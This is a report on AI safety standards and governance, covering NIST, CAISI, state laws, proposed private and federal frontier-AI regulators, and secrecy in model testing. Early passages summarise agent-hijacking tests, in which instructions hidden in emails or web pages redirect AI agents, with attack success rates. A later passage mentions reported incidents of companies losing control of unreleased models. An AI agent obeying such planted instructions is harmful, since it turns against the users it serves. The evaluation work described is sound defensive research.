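NIST also wants to speed up formal standards. In a pilot started in March 2025, its staff collect ideas from anyone, then write a preliminary text called a "zero draft". They offer this draft to a standards body, whose members can change it through the usual consensus process. The first topics were how to test AI systems and how to document models and datasets. Supplying the first text gives NIST considerable influence. The pilot also helps people contribute if they can send comments but can't spend years on a committee.

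The work on testing shows how much basic measurement is still missing. In January 2025 NIST's AI Safety Institute studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. In an existing set of tests, the strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute then developed new attacks with British government testers, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had used only the original tests would have greatly overestimated its agent's safety.

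In January 2026, the institute's successor published draft advice on choosing and running automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and on reporting the results. The following month, it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how they identify themselves to other systems. Test methods like these would let outsiders compare companies' results even if nobody agreed on a safety limit.

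### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The centre kept testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely to obey malicious hidden instructions than agents based on leading American models.

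By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press reported that month that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). The account relies on two unnamed former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

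Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also had trouble keeping leaders. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre.

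The centre has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This may matter more than who the centre reports to. Outsiders could trust NIST's face recognition tests partly because NIST published its methods and every developer's results. If CAISI shares its results only with companies and the White House, standards committees can't use them to choose a test or a limit, and nobody outside can check whether politics affected them.

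### Laws that point to standards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

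SB 53 is much looser than a regulation that incorporates the boiler code. It specifies no document or edition, and a developer can comply by describing a fairly modest use of standards. But its wording can cover new standards without another vote in the legislature. "Industry-consensus best practices" could also include rules that the companies write together.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

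Other state laws make compliance with standards a legal defence. A Texas law in force since January 2026 can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Compliance with these frameworks is voluntary, as it is under Ohio's data breach law.

Legal references to AI standards can be short-lived, as in Colorado. The state's 2024 law on high-risk AI offered a defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and corrected the violations they found. The legislature delayed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one before it took effect, so no company used the defence.

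### Coverage of frontier risks

These documents cover very different parts of the danger from frontier AI:

| Document | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the company identifies it | If the company identifies it | If the company identifies it |
| European drafts for high-risk AI | Mainly attacks on the AI system | Not a specific subject | Mainly through human oversight of one product |
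| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Yes | Yes | Not as a separate risk |
| California's SB 53 | If the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Yes |

The European cybersecurity draft covers the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist attacks, such as tampering with their training data. A frontier model could meet that requirement and still be very good at attacking other people's computers.

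Even the documents that name all three risks let companies set their own limits. Under the EU code, the AI Office can question a company's limit, but two companies can still set different ones. In the best-developed private rules, called frontier safety frameworks, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, compared the companies' frameworks with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894. According to PYMNTS's *Oxford Study Says AI Safety Should Build on Existing Global Standards*, the group found that the companies' frameworks have specific capability thresholds and can change quickly, but vary widely. The group also found that the ISO standards have clear roles, records and regular reviews, but were not designed for systems that can change greatly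 between audits.

The Oxford researchers therefore recommend putting the thresholds inside the ISO process. If a model showed an unexpected ability to find software flaws, for example, the developer would have to start a formal review, record its decision and plan safeguards. An auditor could then check that it had done so. This would improve on a voluntary promise and could use existing certifiers and procedures. The harder problem of choosing the threshold would remain, because ISO 31000 leaves each organisation to set its own criteria.

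In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%, so a standard that combined the companies' existing practices would still have left large gaps. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk, like aviation's target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

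## Plans for a private AI safety standards body

AI companies' safety frameworks vary widely because each company writes its own. In 2025 and 2026, policy researchers, the companies and the Trump administration all drew up plans for private bodies that would write common rules. The idea became more urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a new model, Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

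### Five proposals

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, published the earliest of these plans in April 2025. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government license several private regulators, each of which would write its own standards and audit developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join and which regulator to use. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless or deceitful. A regulator that ignored violations could lose its licence.

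Competing regulators might find better rules than a single regulator would, but they might also compete by being lenient, as some certifiers of building products did before the Grenfell fire. Ball relies on the licensing agency to notice such leniency, a job that Britain's accreditor did badly with the certifiers.

Most of the later plans propose a single body modeled on FINRA, the brokers' regulator that the SEC oversees. In June 2026, Google published a paper proposing such a body, which it called a FARO. According to Thomas, the FARO's rules would also cover foreign models. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

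Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more detailed proposal on July 14. Companies would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The Straits Times quoted Hassabis as writing that the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need expensive staff and computing power. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

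Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the plan for a federally supervised body stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

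Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead without the government. Their tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies have considered several well-known people for chief executive. In September The Information reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and there was no news of a launch by early December.

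| | Ball (2025) | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Administration plan | Companies' authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Competing private regulators | One industry body | One industry-funded body | One independent regulator | The authority |
| Who approves them | The regulator itself, under a government licence | A federal supervisor | A federal supervisor | Probably the SEC | No government agency |
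| Who pays | Probably the developers | Probably industry | Mostly industry | Not reported | Not announced |
| Who must join | Nobody | Frontier developers | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing in the US | Not reported | Nobody by law |
| Who tests | The private regulator audits | Not clear | The body | Not reported | Probably developers and certified auditors |
| What follows a breach | Loss of legal protection | Not clear | Eventually, no US release | Not reported | Not announced |

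### A more complete design

Thomas proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. He later argued that none of the proposals for a supervised body properly explain who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a finding, and he tried to fill these gaps.

The standards body he proposes would have technical staff to write the rules and tests, and separate enforcement staff to examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a company uses only internally would need testing too. Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixes the problem. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to a government supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor could also punish developers directly, so the body would have a reason to act first.

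Thomas's main safeguard against industry control is the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three (FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry). A new independent member would need majority support from both groups, which should keep out people whom either side considers biased. It might also keep out outspoken critics, since the industry members could block them. Developers would jointly elect the industry members instead of each having a seat.

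The supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's response was inadequate. Thomas expects that without that pressure, the body would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The supervisor would have more power than FERC has over NERC, because FERC can't write a standard itself.

Thomas would build the supervisor from the part of the government's AI testing centre that tests models before release. The SEC knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge how much a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Any agency in that role would be open to political pressure, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore wants only the board to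 have the power to remove its members.

Companies that sell computing power would fund the body through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money. Thomas thinks good engineers would cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same freedom to hire, raise money and work quickly, but argues that it never has, though it has repeatedly given these powers to private bodies.

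The full design needs a new law. Thomas suggests that the president first use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the resulting standards. So far, the companies' planned authority has neither a sponsored agreement nor a federal purchasing rule to support it.

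### The September accord

The White House chose a looser arrangement. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and to give safety staff enough authority to prevent the models from hacking. They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent committee of the board.

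President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and it had no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters it was only a start.

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force is following up. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and has experience supervising FINRA from his time running the SEC.

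On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls |
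| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. But the auditors may arrive a month before the company has the internal standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own standards and hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

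The accord and the planned authority could still complement each other. The authority wants to certify auditors, and the six companies will soon need some. If the authority wrote a common audit standard, customers could compare the companies' audit results, which will be hard if each company is audited against its own internal standards.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would give the government a much larger role. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

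| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff working inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | A model needs federal approval before release | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

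The FRONTIER Act gives private organisations the most influence. Under the July version, which has since been revised, a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough, and an auditor would check whether the company followed it. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, supported this version because it used the industry's specialists and didn't write technical details into law. This version is close to Ball's plan, except that the largest developers couldn't opt out.

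The July version also placed more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to publish reports about its models and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also needed a published framework and a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending needed a licensed verifier. That requirement covered about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day.

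Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Private verifiers would supply evidence, but satisfying a verifier wouldn't be enough for a company to release a model.

The SAFE AI Act relies the least on private bodies. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Under the Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. The government testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think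 these powers would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

Its biggest weakness may be that most of its measures would wait 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. The companies' authority could therefore be operating well before any of the bills becomes law.

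### Speed and enforcement

The best argument for a private body is that the companies already have the people and the test data. They can also change a private rule without waiting for Congress. Thomas adds that each company wants its rivals inspected, so somebody will usually support enforcing a given rule. This is less convincing for a body with three founders, because a company that demands a harsh penalty for a rival may later need that rival's vote.

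Critics doubt that the companies would enforce strict rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also called for compulsory independent audits because, they said, companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks legal liability and regulation are needed to change a race whose harms fall on the public.

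The two sides are partly arguing about different bodies. A supervised body like the one Thomas describes could impose binding rules, and a government agency could overrule it. The companies' authority would have only the powers its members gave it by contract. It could write useful tests quickly, but a member that expected to fail one could leave. Members could agree to pay fines, as some electric utilities did in the 1990s, but they would need to be sure antitrust law allowed the agreement.

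### Rivals and open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. The concern is reasonable because a rule can hurt small companies without singling them out. If each release needed $20 million of testing, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to cancel the release.

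Thomas replies that such costs are small next to the cost of training a frontier model. He would require a company to join once it had a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The supervisor could change this threshold, so that existing members couldn't set it to suit themselves. But compute is an imperfect guide, as Thomas accepts, because it measures the scale of training rather than what the model can do. An efficient newcomer could build a dangerous model below the threshold and stay outside the rules.

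Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate because developers can't recall them and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. Thomas proposes holding companies responsible when they offer these models to customers, and creating a public list of models that have passed government-funded tests. A company using a listed model would have to declare that it hasn't weakened the safeguards. This should work for businesses and cloud services, but a determined individual could still download an unlisted model. Companies offering open-weight models would also have to obey the supervisor's rules without any say in the private body, which makes Gomez's complaint harder to dismiss.

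Meta and Nvidia, which have both published open-weight models, are not among the three companies planning the authority. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called warnings that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, but a company can reject those warnings and still accept common tests. Both companies signed the September accord, so if they stay out of the authority, its rules won't bind two of the accord's six signatories.

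### Conditions for a trustworthy body

In a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but they want to change how it is funded. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST.

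The proposal would split the work into three separately funded parts. Only neutral funders would pay for writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Research and public-interest organisations, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the evaluations. This is stricter than FINRA's system, in which industry money supports both the rules and the examiners. The proposal doesn't name the neutral funders, and the government's own testing centre has little money to spare.

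Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models. A company can currently decide for each release what an evaluator may see, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. A body that depends on that permission has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The other conditions include seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer.

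Their advice on certificates is more debatable. Because models change quickly and tests become outdated, they would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day. This avoids relying too much on old test results, but it has the same weakness as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The body would therefore need test results as well, even provisional ones.

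The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the most important requirements in the blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published in June, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. Somebody has to develop those methods first, and a new standards body would face the same problem whoever supervised it.

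### How to be open about secret tests

A standards body normally publishes its documents so that everyone can read the rules. But an AI test loses much of its value if developers see the questions, because a model can learn the answers in training. A detailed report on a model that is good at hacking could also help criminals. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every company's models would be a major target for foreign spies.

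Secrecy also extends to the federal government's own testing arrangements. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give national security agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable cyber models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't let the government approve or block a release. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government would not release information about the framework.

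There are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they don't justify hiding the whole framework. If the rules are secret, a small developer can't prepare for a review, and outsiders can't tell whether two companies got the same treatment. NIST strikes a better balance in its face recognition tests by keeping the photos secret but publishing the methods and results.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for AI. The public would get an unclassified rating, the developer would get confidential findings about its model, and only people with security clearances would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want the standards body to set these levels before it makes its first classified finding, since secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits.

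For a hacking test, the body could publish:

- which models need the test, and when
- the kinds of systems the model has to attack, and how much time and computing power it gets
- the pass mark, and who chose it and why
- each model's result, with the margin of error
- how a developer can appeal

The standards body would keep the target systems and the successful attacks secret. It could regularly replace some targets and publish the old ones once their owners had fixed the flaws, so that outside researchers could judge whether the test had been good. A few cleared reviewers with no ties to the developers could inspect the current test.

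Intelligence agencies probably know things that would make the test more realistic. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a small group with security clearances advise on the test's design but not write it. NIST's experience with the National Security Agency's random number generator is a good reason for that limit.

### One rule by three routes

Suppose someone proposes this rule in January 2027: before releasing a frontier model, the developer must test whether it can break into 40 practice computer networks without human help. If it gets into more than 10% of them, the developer must add safeguards and pass a new test before release. The rule and its numbers are invented.

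At ISO, a national member would have to propose the rule. If the committee approved the project in April 2027 and took the full 36 months, members would hold the final vote in spring 2030 and ISO would publish the standard that summer. The committee might well drop the 10% limit to get agreement, just as the European committee left acceptable risk levels out of its draft on risk management. ISO publishes its standards, so another organisation would have to run the practice networks and keep them secret.

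The power industry's standard on solar and wind farms is a useful guide to how long a body like NERC would take. FERC approved the standard 21 months after ordering it. At that pace, an AI regulator that ordered a rule in January 2027 could approve it in October 2028, but no such regulator exists. If Congress passed a law in July 2027 and it took effect after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act would, the same process would end in October 2030, slightly later than the ISO process would.

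The companies' authority would probably produce a rule fastest. It has not published a procedure, so any date is a guess. The EU's code of practice took less than a year, and the three companies already test their models for hacking ability. If the authority opens in March 2027, it could plausibly have a rule by early 2028.

| | ISO committee | NERC-style body | Companies' authority |
|---|---|---|---|
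| Rule ready | Summer 2030, if the committee uses its full time | October 2030, assuming a law passes in July 2027 | Early 2028 (assumption) |
| Final approver | ISO's national members | A federal regulator | The authority's board (assumption) |
| Checker | A certifier, if the developer hires one | The body's own auditors | An outside auditor certified by the authority |
| Sanction | Loss of the certificate | Fines, assumed here to be up to $1 million a day | Public criticism or expulsion (assumption) |

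Suppose the rule is in force and a model breaks into six of the 40 networks, or 15%. The developer releases it anyway, arguing that 40 networks are too few to prove anything. The objection is reasonable because, if the networks are a random sample of similar ones, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29% (95% confidence interval). The rule should have specified whether the limit applies to the measured score or to the true rate.

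Under the ISO standard, a certifier might withdraw the developer's certificate at the next audit, but the model could stay on sale unless a law or contract required compliance. The NERC-style body could hear the argument about sample size and still impose a fine. A fine of $1 million a day for 30 days would total $30 million, or about two days' sales for a company with $5 billion in yearly revenue. A developer in close competition with others might decide to pay, so the regulator would also need the power to stop the release.

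The companies' authority could expel the developer, but the developer could keep selling the model. Expulsion would hurt much more if federal agencies bought only from members in good standing, as Thomas's interim plan would allow, or if insurers refused to cover anyone else.

The authority could also combine two of these routes by sending its finished rule to ISO through a national member. Under ISO's new adoption process, countries could approve it in about five months, by the middle of 2028. They could vote on the rule but not change the 10% limit.
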